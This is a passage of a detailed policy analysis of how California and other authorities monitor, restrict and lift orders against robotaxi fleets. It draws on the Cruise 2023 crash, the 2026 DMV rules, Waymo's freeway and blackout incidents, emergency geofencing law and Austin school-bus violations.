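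The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the $8 million settlement Cruise paid the injured woman. Losing the permit affected Cruise's business at once, while the first penalty came more than eight months after the crash. Fines that late may make the next company more careful, but they could not help the DMV get its video sooner.

The suspension had no set end date. The DMV asked Cruise for an analysis of the crash's cause, proof that it had tested its changes, and an explanation of why it had not initially shared complete footage. By 27 October Cruise had decided to pause driverless operations in every market. On 2 November it filed a recall covering 950 driving systems, with a software update that it said would have kept the car still after the impact. The recall confirmed that the defect was real, so the DMV's order was not a false halt at the time, but it does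 not establish whether the cars were still too dangerous to run a year later.

Cruise never got its driverless permits back. The DMV's 2023 order was a suspension and came with a form for requesting reinstatement, though the California Assembly describes it as a revocation. By the end of 2024 General Motors had announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, and in February 2025 the company said its passenger service would not return. General Motors still uses some of the technology in driver-assistance systems for private cars.

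### What companies must report now

The main federal reporting rule, NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order, covers specified crashes involving automated driving systems. In 2023 a company had to file its first report within one day, update it on the tenth day, and describe events before, during and after the crash. In June 2025 NHTSA amended the order to give companies five days to report the most serious crashes.

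Since April 2026 California has required companies to send the DMV crash data in the same format that NHTSA uses, and that duty continues even if the federal government drops its own. The change also closed a gap in the state's rules, which had required less information about crashes once a company had permission to serve the public. In 2023 the crash form with a written description applied to cars on testing permits. The car that dragged the pedestrian was on a deployment permit, so Cruise concluded that it did not have to file the form. It sent California only an insurance report with no account of the crash.

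Companies must now also report each *vehicle immobilisation*, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue unless it is retrieved or a human drives it, on the spot or remotely. They must report how long the stop lasted, what they tried before a human took over, and whether the car blocked emergency crews, stood on rail tracks, or was one of several of their cars to stop at once. Previously, the DMV learned of such stops only from social media and the news.

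Police can add evidence by issuing a notice of noncompliance, which the company must forward to the DMV, within 24 hours in urgent cases. The officer records the alleged violation, its time and place, and confirmation that the automated system was engaged. The DMV can then ask the company for video and technical data. The notice carries more weight than a 911 call, but it still reaches the DMV through the company it concerns.

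### What the new rules would have caught in 2023

Immobilisation reports would have helped most before the August vote. The city's count of 92 stops came from people who happened to call 911. A count from the companies would have included stops that nobody called about, and the CPUC could not easily have dismissed it as anecdotal. It might also have shown that the problem was smaller than the city feared. But the definition of immobilisation leaves out a car that blocks a fire engine for several minutes and then drives away by itself. A police notice could cover that case if an officer saw it and the car broke a traffic law.

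The rules would have helped less with the dragging. The DMV would have received a copy of Cruise's federal crash report, but Cruise left the dragging out of that report, even though the federal order already required a description of events after the crash. Today's five-day deadline might give a company time to write a more accurate first report, but in 2023 it would have let Cruise wait until 7 October to file anything.

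An immobilisation report would probably have recorded that the car was stuck at an emergency scene, but the required details do not include whether the car had just moved with someone underneath. The data recorder in California's rules is not designed for this kind of failure either. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the 2026 rules, defines it as a device that records sensor information for the 30 seconds before a collision, and the dragging happened after the collision.

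A police notice would have had a better chance of alerting the DMV in time. Officers reached the scene after the car had stopped, but the police saw the full video the following afternoon. An officer could have issued an urgent notice that day if watching a recording counts as observing a violation and if the car's movement broke a traffic law, though neither is certain. Cruise would then have had to forward the notice by 4 October, nine days before the DMV received the video.

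The 2026 rules also let the DMV act against a company that ignores its requests for information. This might have made Cruise answer the letter of 10 October sooner, but by then the DMV already knew enough to request the information.

The agencies finally learned the facts from the unedited video, which Cruise's systems had produced within five hours of the crash. A rule requiring operators to send such footage to every regulator within a day of any injury would have given the DMV its copy on 3 October. The workload would be modest, because companies have reported only 218 injury crashes to NHTSA since 2021, by the California Assembly's count, or fewer than one a week nationwide.

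## Issuing, limiting and lifting an emergency order

A regulator with good evidence of a hazard still has to decide how fast to act, how much of the service to stop and, later, what proof of a repair to accept. California adopted new rules on these decisions on 28 April 2026. They went through three public comment periods between April 2025 and February 2026, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. Twenty days after adoption, seven Waymo cars drove into closed lanes on Bay Area freeways.

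### The two routes to an order

The grounds for an order determine whether the company gets 30 days' notice or none.

| | Ordinary order | Immediate order |
|---|---|---|
| Main grounds | Breach of the permit rules, lapsed insurance, misleading information, unanswered requests, unreasonable risk of injury | Imminent hazard, misrepresentation about safety, an open federal recall, undisclosed automated functions |
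| Notice | 30 days | None |
| Company's deadline to request a hearing | 10 days after receiving the order, if it wants the hearing before the order takes effect | 5 days after receiving the order |
| When the hearing takes place | Before the order takes effect | Within 21 days of the request |
| Effect of the request | The order waits if the DMV has not decided by the effective date | None; the order stays in force |

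Several of the immediate grounds rest on a finding that someone else has already made. For example, if NHTSA determines that a company's driving system disables a federally required safety feature, the DMV can act on that determination without repeating the work. The DMV can also act on an open recall, where the manufacturer itself has usually reported the defect.

The recall ground lets the DMV suspend every recalled car on every road, even if the fault arises only on some roads. Waymo's June 2026 recall covered 3,871 vehicles for a fault that arose only on freeways, so a suspension on this ground could have taken them off surface streets too. The DMV doesn't have to use this power, and restricting the cars to surface streets would fit such a fault better.

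A company that gives the DMV incorrect or misleading information normally gets 30 days' notice, but the DMV can act immediately if the company misrepresents the safety of its driving system. If a company fails to answer the DMV's questions, that failure alone only allows the DMV to act with 30 days' notice. A company with something to hide is therefore better off staying silent than lying, because silence gains it at least a month unless the DMV can show an imminent hazard from other evidence.

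The DMV can get information more quickly by sending a *preliminary information notice* about a particular incident, and it can shorten the time for a reply if it believes an imminent hazard may exist. A credible report on a public platform is enough to justify a notice, so officials can act on a video posted by a passenger. They can ask the company to identify every similar incident, supply footage and name the software version in each car. These questions would have been useful in the Cruise case, where the DMV needed to know what the rest of the fleet would do. But the rules don't specify how many hours the company has to reply, even in an emergency.

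### Stopping part of a service

Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can order the kind of fleet cut it had to negotiate with Cruise in 2023. It can also limit the cars to certain areas, types of road, hours or weather, or require a person on board. This list is not exhaustive, and the DMV also mentions speed limits.

The DMV may choose one of these measures when it decides that the problem does not call for a full suspension. To do so, it needs some idea of the cause. If cars misread traffic cones, for example, keeping them off roads with long-running closures removes most of the exposure. But if officials know only that a car behaved strangely, they have no sensible way to choose between limiting hours and limiting area. A narrow order issued too early can leave the same hazard on other roads or at other times.

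Requiring a person on board does not depend on knowing where the fault will appear, because the person can intervene wherever it does. But it also removes most of the commercial reason for running a robotaxi, which may be why a company would fight it as hard as a suspension. A supervisor who is bored after watching the car behave perfectly for three weeks is also not a very reliable safeguard.

The rules on immediate restrictions are awkwardly drafted. The section on narrower measures is in the article on public deployment, but it allows immediate restrictions when a company's "testing" poses an imminent hazard. A company could argue that this power does not cover a commercial service. The argument would probably fail, because the next section separately allows an immediate restriction when "deployment" poses an imminent hazard.

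### Why the order can come before the hearing

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from taking a person's property "without due process of law". Courts count a company as a person for this purpose and generally treat a licence a state has already granted as property. Due process normally requires notice and a hearing before the loss, so a regulator that stops a fleet before holding a hearing needs a justification.

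Courts have long let governments act before holding a hearing when the public is in danger. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let the city seize and destroy, without a prior hearing, poultry that inspectors considered rotten. The owner could sue afterwards and try to prove that the meat had been sound.

The modern test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The federal government had stopped a man's disability payments after reviewing written reports and offered him a hearing only later. The Supreme Court upheld the procedure after weighing three things: how much the loss would hurt him, how likely a mistake was and how much an earlier hearing would reduce that risk, and what the government would lose by waiting.

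The test gives different answers for different orders against a robotaxi fleet. A company loses much more from a full suspension than from losing one type of road, so a narrow order is easier to defend. The chance of a mistake depends on the legal ground for the order. Officials can use camera footage and software logs to establish whether a car entered a closed lane, and a hearing would add little. Whether a company deliberately misled officials is harder to decide from documents alone, because it depends on what people said and whether they are telling the truth. After lawyers had interviewed 88 people, Cruise and the DMV still disagreed about who had shown what to whom. An immediate order based only on misrepresentation is therefore more open to challenge than one based on danger, even though California's rules treat the two alike.

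The public interest in acting quickly is strongest where harm would be irreversible. A driverless car could hit a road worker during a 30-day wait for a hearing. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), which concerned a federal law letting officials immediately stop a mine that posed an imminent danger to the public. Those orders expired after 30 days unless the government held a public hearing. California's orders against driverless fleets have no expiry date, so the company's protection is its right to demand a hearing.

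### How soon the hearing must come, and who decides

*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) concerned a New York harness-racing trainer whose horse tested positive for a drug after a race. The state suspended his licence for 15 days without a prior hearing. The Supreme Court accepted this because the test gave the state good reason to think he was at fault and quick action served the interests of racing. But it ruled for the trainer on the later hearing, because state law set no date for it and then gave officials another 30 days to decide. He could have served the whole suspension before anyone considered his defence.

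Nine years later, in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court considered the case of a bank president whom a federal regulator had suspended after a grand jury indicted him. The law entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of his request and a decision within another 60 days. The Court unanimously upheld this timetable, partly because the indictment gave some independent assurance that the suspension was not baseless. It said that the acceptable delay depends on the harm the delay causes, the government's reasons for the delay and the chance that the first decision was wrong.

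California's timetable looks safe by comparison. The DMV must hold a hearing within 21 days of a request, so a company that takes all five days to request one must get it within 26 days of receiving the order. For the decision, the rules refer to the hearing procedure for refused permits, which gives the DMV 30 days after the hearing to announce a result. If that limit applies here, the whole process takes at most 56 days, compared with 90 in *Mallen*. The rules would be clearer if they stated the limit for emergency orders directly. They also provide no remedy if the DMV misses the 21-day deadline, whereas an ordinary order cannot take effect until the DMV has decided.

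A fast hearing is of little use if the company doesn't know what it has to answer. At a minimum, it needs the reasons for the order, the evidence behind them, time to respond, and a decision that addresses its response. It does not necessarily need live witnesses, which *Mallen* allowed the regulator to refuse in some cases. In California, the hearing covers only whether one of the listed grounds exists. Waymo could argue, for instance, that three cars in one closure do not amount to an imminent hazard, but a general complaint that the order costs too much would be irrelevant.

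The weakest part of the procedure is that the DMV's director hears the case or appoints one of the department's own officers or employees to hear it. To rule against the order, a director who had approved it would have to announce that it was a mistake, possibly after weeks of national coverage, and an employee would have to overrule the director.

This arrangement can be lawful. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed a Wisconsin medical board to investigate a doctor and then decide whether to suspend his licence, because courts presume that officials are honest unless there is evidence of bias. But in 2022 a California appeal court ruled against the DMV over its hearings for suspended drivers, in which one employee both presented the department's case and decided it. The same objection would apply to a robotaxi hearing if the officer had helped to build the case against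 the company.

Having an administrative judge from outside the DMV hear the case would make an emergency order fairer to the company and more credible, since a finding that survived an independent hearing would be harder to dismiss as bureaucratic caution. The state already has such judges. DMV staff understand driving systems and can meet within three weeks, but expert witnesses could explain the technology to an outside judge. Using outside judges would add very little work, since Waymo was only the third driverless-car company to face formal action from the DMV.

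### Waymo's first freeway failures

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In Phoenix on 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone, and five more did so on 19 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted. The company's safety committee restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars recognised and responded to closures.

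Despite those measures, seven cars drove between the cones into active construction zones in the Bay Area on 18 May. Some had failed to recognise the zone, and others had given too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who described the car swerving around huge trucks and speeding away from police.

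Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It is unclear whether the DMV also ordered this. In explaining the DMV's November decision, its spokesperson mentioned "a prior restriction" after the May incidents but did not say who had imposed it. Waymo told Quartz (2026) that it had "voluntarily restricted" freeway operations, and in its filing the company attributed the decision to its own committee. No DMV order from May has become public, so the restriction was more likely voluntary. The difference matters because a company can end its own pause without anyone's permission.

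The repair then moved faster than the paperwork:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decided to conduct a recall |
| 16 June | Waymo began installing the new software |
| 17 June | Waymo filed its recall report, which described the repair only as "software improvements" and "operational protocols" |
| 25 June | Waymo began to resume freeway operations |
| 29 June | The last driverless vehicles received the software |
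| 2 July | Waymo filed an amended report explaining what the software changed |
| Late July | Freeway rides for the public resumed |

Waymo's cars had been back on freeways for a week by the time the company explained the repair in its recall filing. Waymo may have told officials more in private, but a recall does not require a manufacturer to prove that a software repair works before returning the vehicles to the road.

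The amended report, which NHTSA published, describes sensible changes. The updated software was better at recognising freeway construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. It also responded better to emergency vehicles in these zones. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and let remote staff give more help to a car that entered one.

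The slower speed and the better response to emergency vehicles depended on the car detecting that it might be in a construction zone, which was one of the things it had failed to do in May. If a car missed a construction zone again, those protections would not start.

### The order of 11 November

On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280 in the city, a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles running a *traffic break*, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. According to Potter's description of the footage, which spread widely online, an officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down.

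The DMV restricted Waymo's permits for deployment and for driverless testing on 11 November, six days after the first incident. It found an imminent hazard because of "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. The order does not affect service on surface streets, which Waymo says provides more than half a million trips a week. Two earlier emergency orders, against Pony.ai in 2021 and Cruise in 2023, each came about three weeks after the incident that prompted them.

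If the DMV had used the ordinary route and given notice on 11 November, Waymo's cars could have stayed on the freeways until 11 December. They could have stayed longer if Waymo had asked for a hearing and the DMV had not finished it by then.

Waymo paused freeway rides in its other markets on the same day as California's order, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). In May, the company had restricted its cars the day after the incidents, without any known order. In November, paid freeway rides continued for six days, until California acted. This is only one case, but it suggests that a regulator should not assume a company will pause as quickly the second time.

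According to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026), the order became public on 17 November, when the *San Francisco Business Times* reported it. For the six days before that, riders, road crews and city officials had no announcement of the finding that the cars posed an imminent hazard. The rules require a company under such an order to notify the owners of the affected vehicles and give the reason, which would inform the public if the cars were privately owned. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so this rule did not require it to notify anyone else.

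If Waymo received the order on 11 November, its deadline to request a hearing was 16 November, a day before outsiders could have asked whether it would request one. A request on the last day would have required a hearing by 7 December.

In public, Waymo disputed the seriousness of the incidents more than the order itself. It said that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the DMV to resume freeway driving. Potter quotes it as calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The absence of injuries is relevant to how dangerous the cars were, but the law does not require the state to wait until a car hits a worker. The word "isolated" is harder to defend, because Waymo's own filing listed 13 entries into construction zones in April and May, and the company had already made two sets of changes to stop them.

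The order raises the question of why the DMV restricted the cars only on freeways. That restriction fits the incident on Route 101 well, but the one on Interstate 280 concerned a car's response to police, who also direct traffic on ordinary streets. The trouble with police hand signals that led to Waymo's November recall is not confined to freeways either. Lower speeds on surface streets make a mistake less dangerous, which is a reasonable argument for restricting only freeway driving, but the DMV did not make it in its public statement.

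### What it takes to lift the order

The question at a hearing on an emergency order is whether the DMV had grounds to issue it. In California, an agency that takes away a licence ordinarily has to prove its case. Once the order stands, the burden of proof moves to the company, which must submit data showing how it has dealt with the deficiencies.

To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the roads where they are designed to drive, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The restriction remains if the DMV finds that deficiencies persist or if new information points to a continuing hazard. By mid-November, the DMV had given no timeline.

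The rules give little guidance on how much proof a company needs to get its cars back on the road. One provision keeps them off the road until the DMV has verified that the company "has described" how it addressed the problem, which is a low bar if read literally. The next sentence requires the DMV to be satisfied that the company has addressed it. Neither requires a road test or an outside review. As written, the rules could set a more definite test for a company's first trip on a freeway than for its return after a failure there, because adding a new type of road to a permit requires an updated safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe) and at least 25,000 test miles.

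The DMV can ask for more, and it has good reason to, given Waymo's record. The changes after April did not prevent the failures in May, and the June recall did not prevent those in November. Nearly 100 days passed between the return of public freeway rides in late July and the incident at Burlingame. Anyone who judged the repair in October by the absence of reported incursions would have thought it had worked.

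A clean record is weak evidence of safety unless the cars have met the hazard many times. Suppose a car has a chance *p* of wrongly entering a closure each time it meets one. The chance of passing *n* closures without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a value for *p* of about 3/*n*, which is the highest failure rate that remains plausible after *n* clean encounters. After 300 clean encounters, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 encounters without a failure.

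Even that is optimistic, because it treats each encounter as independent. Waymo's failures clustered, with five cars in one day in Phoenix, seven in one day in the Bay Area and three in a single closure at Burlingame. The cars share software, so if one misreads a layout of cones, the next will probably misread it too. Repeated passes through the same closure therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of passes through different closures.

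The DMV should therefore ask how many closures the repaired cars have encountered, how varied those closures were, and whether they included layouts like those in April, May and November. Total mileage would be a poor measure, since a car can drive a long way on an open freeway without encountering a closure. Simulation can supply more encounters, but only of the kinds engineers think to simulate, and whatever tests Waymo ran in June did not catch the November failures.

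Waymo can collect some of this evidence while the order is in force, because the order bars only driverless operation. The company is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. When a specialist takes over before the car reaches the cones, Waymo can record a failure that might otherwise have injured someone. If the DMV required the company to report every such takeover near a closure, it could judge the repair without relying on it to protect road crews.

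The DMV could then lift the order in steps, using the same measures it can use to impose one. It might first allow a small number of driverless cars on freeways in daytime, then extend the hours once they had encountered an agreed number of closures without entering any. Night driving should probably come last, since road crews do much of their freeway work at night. If the new software is in fact safe, going slowly keeps passengers off freeways longer than necessary. But in July, as far as the public record shows, Waymo itself decided when its repair was good enough, and road crews were put at risk when it was not.

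The rules give the company less protection against an order that lasts too long. They set no deadline for the DMV to answer a request to lift an order, and the right to a hearing expires five days after the order arrives. If the DMV kept finding the data insufficient, it could keep a safe fleet off the freeways for years, and the company would probably have to ask a court to intervene. Requiring the DMV to reply with reasons within, say, 60 days would fix this without lowering the standard of proof.

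### Pony.ai's partial return

An emergency order can end without the company regaining what it lost, as happened to Pony.ai. Its crash in Fremont on 28 October 2021 injured nobody, and the order that followed on 19 November suspended only its permit for driverless testing. The company could still test with a safety driver under a separate permit.

The DMV revoked that second permit in May 2022 because Pony.ai had not properly monitored the driving records of its safety drivers, a reason unrelated to the software fault that caused the crash. Pony.ai regained only that permission in December 2022, so it still could not test without a driver.

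| | Pony.ai | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First incident behind the order | 28 October 2021 | 2 October 2023 | 5 November 2026 |
| Days until the order | 22 | 22 | 6 |
| What the order stopped | Driverless testing | All driverless operation | Driverless operation on freeways |
| What the company could still do | Test with a safety driver | Test with a safety driver | Carry passengers on surface streets, and test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel |
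| Outcome | Testing with a safety driver restored in December 2022, after a separate revocation | No driverless permit restored | No date for lifting by mid-November 2026 |

Requiring a safety driver was a cautious way to let Pony.ai return without the DMV having to fully understand the software. The company could also afford it, since it had only a handful of test cars and no paying passengers in driverless cars in the state. Waymo would lose far more under the same condition, so it has a stronger incentive to produce convincing evidence and to press for an early decision.

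## Clearing driverless vehicles from a street within minutes

In a fire, a shooting or a blackout, someone in the dispatch centre or on the street has to be able to move the cars. A fire engine may reach a burning building four minutes after the call, while the fastest emergency order California's DMV has issued against a robotaxi company came six days after the incident that prompted it. Even an instant suspension might not help, because it ends a company's permission to drive but doesn't clear the cars already blocking the street.

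A minimal risk condition is usually the safe choice for a car in trouble, but a car that stops in a traffic lane can hold up an ambulance. In ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026), a fire department official said the city's fire engines have ended up nose to nose with Waymo cars that detected the siren and stopped. A human driver facing a fire engine in a narrow street would probably back up. The department had 31 internal reports about driverless cars by July 2026.

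### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on the Saturday before Christmas. Waymo (2026) told the CPUC that between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some accounts mistakenly report this as 1,500 stalled cars. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops. Waymo also warned that the total includes stops with ordinary causes, such as a congested merge.

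The city's count was much smaller and included only reported incidents. City staff identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, according to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. The agency believes many incidents went unrecorded because its staff had more urgent work.

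Three of the incidents affected the fire department directly. At the substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. On Grant Avenue in Chinatown, another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, although the city had sent companies two messages telling them to avoid the area.

Between about 3 p.m. and 8 p.m., dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more 911 calls than on an average day.

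Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually texted Waymo's chief executive about the car on Grant Avenue at 5:46 p.m., and he kept sending locations for the next three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The city had needed a text from the mayor once before, in June 2025, after five hotline calls produced no effective response. Few fire crews can rely on this option, because it requires a mayor who has the chief executive's number.

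Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m., yet the city received the most reports between 6 p.m. and 8 p.m. The suspension stopped new trips, but the cars still had to park or return to their depots through the same dark junctions.

### How a shortage of remote staff stopped the cars

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. Some lights had failed by noon without causing notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, remote workers took longer to answer, and some cars sat waiting at junctions.

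A queue like this can form quickly once requests outpace the staff. Suppose the staff can answer 60 requests a minute. Waits stay short if cars send 50 a minute, but if they send 70, the queue grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to answer. The real numbers are not public. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Waymo also said that the surge had delayed answers on the first responders' hotline, at a time when more cars needed moving.

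Robotaxis also blocked one another. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, staff may have to move these cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car separately.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark traffic lights. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often. These are sensible fixes for another blackout, but an earthquake would prompt requests about other problems, such as rubble or closed bridges, and could overload the same staff.

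Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge" and told the CPUC that it raised no safety issue for the commission's new rules. The head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre disagreed in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), saying "California loses power all the time." The city asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet and joint exercises to test them.

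### The powers in Assembly Bill 1777

California's legislature had passed a law for such emergencies in 2024, but its main requirements took effect only on 1 July 2026. Assembly Bill 1777 lets dispatchers, police officers, firefighters and other first responders send an emergency geofencing message to a robotaxi company. *California § 38751* (Counsel Stack, 2024) defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected event that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. The message must include the restriction's initial duration, based on a reasonable assessment, and officials can extend it if necessary.

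The two-minute deadline applies only to the company's instruction to its fleet. The act sets no deadline for the last car to be gone.

Companies must also run a free emergency phone line whenever their cars are on public roads, and a person who knows the status of the fleet must answer within 30 seconds. A first responder beside a car must be able to reach such a person equally fast through a two-way voice device. The remote worker must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the responder directs, or let the responder move it. If the car has a manual override, police and firefighters must have access to it and receive training.

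San Francisco was already sending companies messages asking them to avoid an area before the act took effect, including the two about Grant Avenue. The act turned these requests into legal duties with a deadline. According to the California DMV, a company that ignores a message risks having its permit restricted or suspended. A company must also certify that it can meet these requirements when it applies for a deployment permit or an expansion of one. Requiring certification at that point may help, since San Francisco has found companies most cooperative while a permit decision is pending.

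### A fire, minute by minute

Suppose a fire breaks out in a block of flats on a narrow street, with seven robotaxis nearby.

| Time | What happens | What the act requires |
|---|---|---|
| 6:00 p.m. | A dispatcher sends fire engines, and a message to each robotaxi company covering four blocks for one hour | A location and an initial duration |
| 6:02 p.m. | The companies instruct their fleets, and five of the seven cars drive out | An instruction to the fleet within two minutes |
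| 6:04 p.m. | The first engine arrives and meets a robotaxi that has stopped in front of it; traffic has trapped another car out of the way | No deadline for clearing the area |
| 6:05 p.m. | A firefighter uses the car's voice device and reaches a remote worker | An answer within 30 seconds |
| 6:06 p.m. | The remote worker reverses the car into a side street | The ability to move the car, but no deadline for doing so |
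| 6:55 p.m. | The fire is still burning, so the commander extends the restriction by an hour | An extension where necessary |

The robotaxi costs this crew about two minutes. On Grant Avenue, a dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the city's first message.

### Where the procedure can fail

The first weakness is in how officials send messages to companies. A company has 30 business days after an official's first notice to explain how to do this, so a city that gave notice on 1 July might have waited until mid-August. The act allows any "commonly available" means of communication and does not require companies to share a format, so a dispatcher in a city with four operators might have to send the same warning in four ways while also dispatching fire engines.

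An instruction also has to reach the cars. The California DMV requires a backup communications network and a description of what the cars will do if the link degrades or fails. But an earthquake could damage both networks, and someone would then have to move each car by hand. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) reported that a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo car out of the way of emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion at a block of flats in Dallas. The constable could do this because the car had a steering wheel, which some robotaxis, including Zoox's, lack.

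Some cars will receive the instruction but be unable to follow it because traffic, a fire hose or another robotaxi is in the way. Remote staff can help with a few such cars at a time. In a citywide emergency, the rule that someone must answer the phone within 30 seconds could hide a staff shortage, because a company could have enough people to answer the phone but too few to move the cars.

An official could also mark too large an area. The act limits messages to emergencies but sets no maximum size for the area. Closing half a city because of one fire would send hundreds of cars onto the surrounding streets at once, possibly into the path of the fire engines. It could also strand people who were relying on a robotaxi to get away. A dispatcher with little information has a reason to draw the area generously, because a zone that is too small harms the fire crew, while one that is too large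 mostly harms strangers. Drawing the zones in advance for hospitals, evacuation routes and fire stations would reduce the guesswork.

### Why this is not a local veto

A city cannot use the act to impose a general ban on robotaxis. Cars that stall in bus lanes every evening are a predictable nuisance, so they would be hard to classify as a sudden, unexpected event. The fleet can keep operating outside the marked area, and the restriction ends when its stated time runs out unless an official extends it.

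This makes it reasonable to let a dispatcher use the power without a hearing. A mistaken message about four blocks might stop a company's trips there for an hour, whereas a mistaken suspension of its permit could close its business in the state. Local officials are also most likely to know where the fire is. The act does not cap the number of extensions, so a hostile city could try to stretch an emergency for weeks. But the company could refuse and argue its case to the DMV, which decides whether to penalise the company.

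The same arrangement leaves the city dependent on the state when a company is at fault. Under the act, a fire chief can send a message but cannot fine a company that ignores it. A newer law, Senate Bill 1246, partly changes this. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*. It allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when driverless cars obstruct emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and requires stronger operator support from 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The penalty would probably have applied in the case of the ambulance that lost 40 minutes in the blackout, but it would not apply to a car that blocked a fire engine for 25 minutes, even though a fire can spread through a house in much less time.

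### The first months of use

The act does not require anyone to publish how many messages officials send or how quickly the cars leave, so there is little early evidence. Three days after the powers took effect, more than 30 Waymo cars became stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026). Several ran out of power, and crews had to tow them. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed and that it had worked closely with the city's emergency centre. It is unclear whether officials sent a geofencing message that night, but a message could not have moved the cars that had run out of power.

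For Fleet Week in October, the city kept Waymo and Zoox out of the Presidio and large parts of the waterfront, citing lessons from July. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* described this as the first such restriction for Fleet Week, though they are common for other large events. Because Fleet Week was a scheduled event and not a sudden emergency, the restriction probably relied on the companies' cooperation or on the city's ordinary control of its streets. It was also an easier test than a fire, because the companies had days to prepare.

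NHTSA demanded solutions in the same week as the fireworks inquiry. In a letter to the industry on 8 July, the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, according to Reuters' *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, US says* (2026). Some cars had failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones.

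Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the letter also called a driverless car that cannot safely interact with first responders "a danger to the general public". That wording would suit a future defect case. Waymo's November recall, which partly concerned police hand signals, shows that this kind of failure can count as a safety defect.

Later in July, Bay Area congressman Kevin Mullin introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which supporters say would set national standards to stop driverless cars from impeding emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). For now, the two-minute rule applies only in California, and a fire crew in Dallas has to rely on the emergency plan the company gave Texas.

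## When a city wants a halt it cannot order

In November 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, demanded that Waymo keep its driverless cars off the roads for about eight hours a day, because the cars kept passing school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo refused. Neither the district nor the city had the power to order a halt, and the state had not yet issued Waymo a permit that it could suspend.

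The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD), a local government separate from the city, put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The cameras gave Austin ISD video of Waymo vehicles illegally passing its buses, whereas San Francisco had needed 911 calls to count stalled robotaxis.

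Texas drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is loading or unloading students with its red lights flashing. By 20 November, Austin ISD had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week, according to its letter to the company, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). In one case, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when the car drove past the bus.

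### Why the cars drove on

Some of the cars stopped correctly but set off too early. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault involved a feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the system could wrongly judge that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the way, and move it past the bus.

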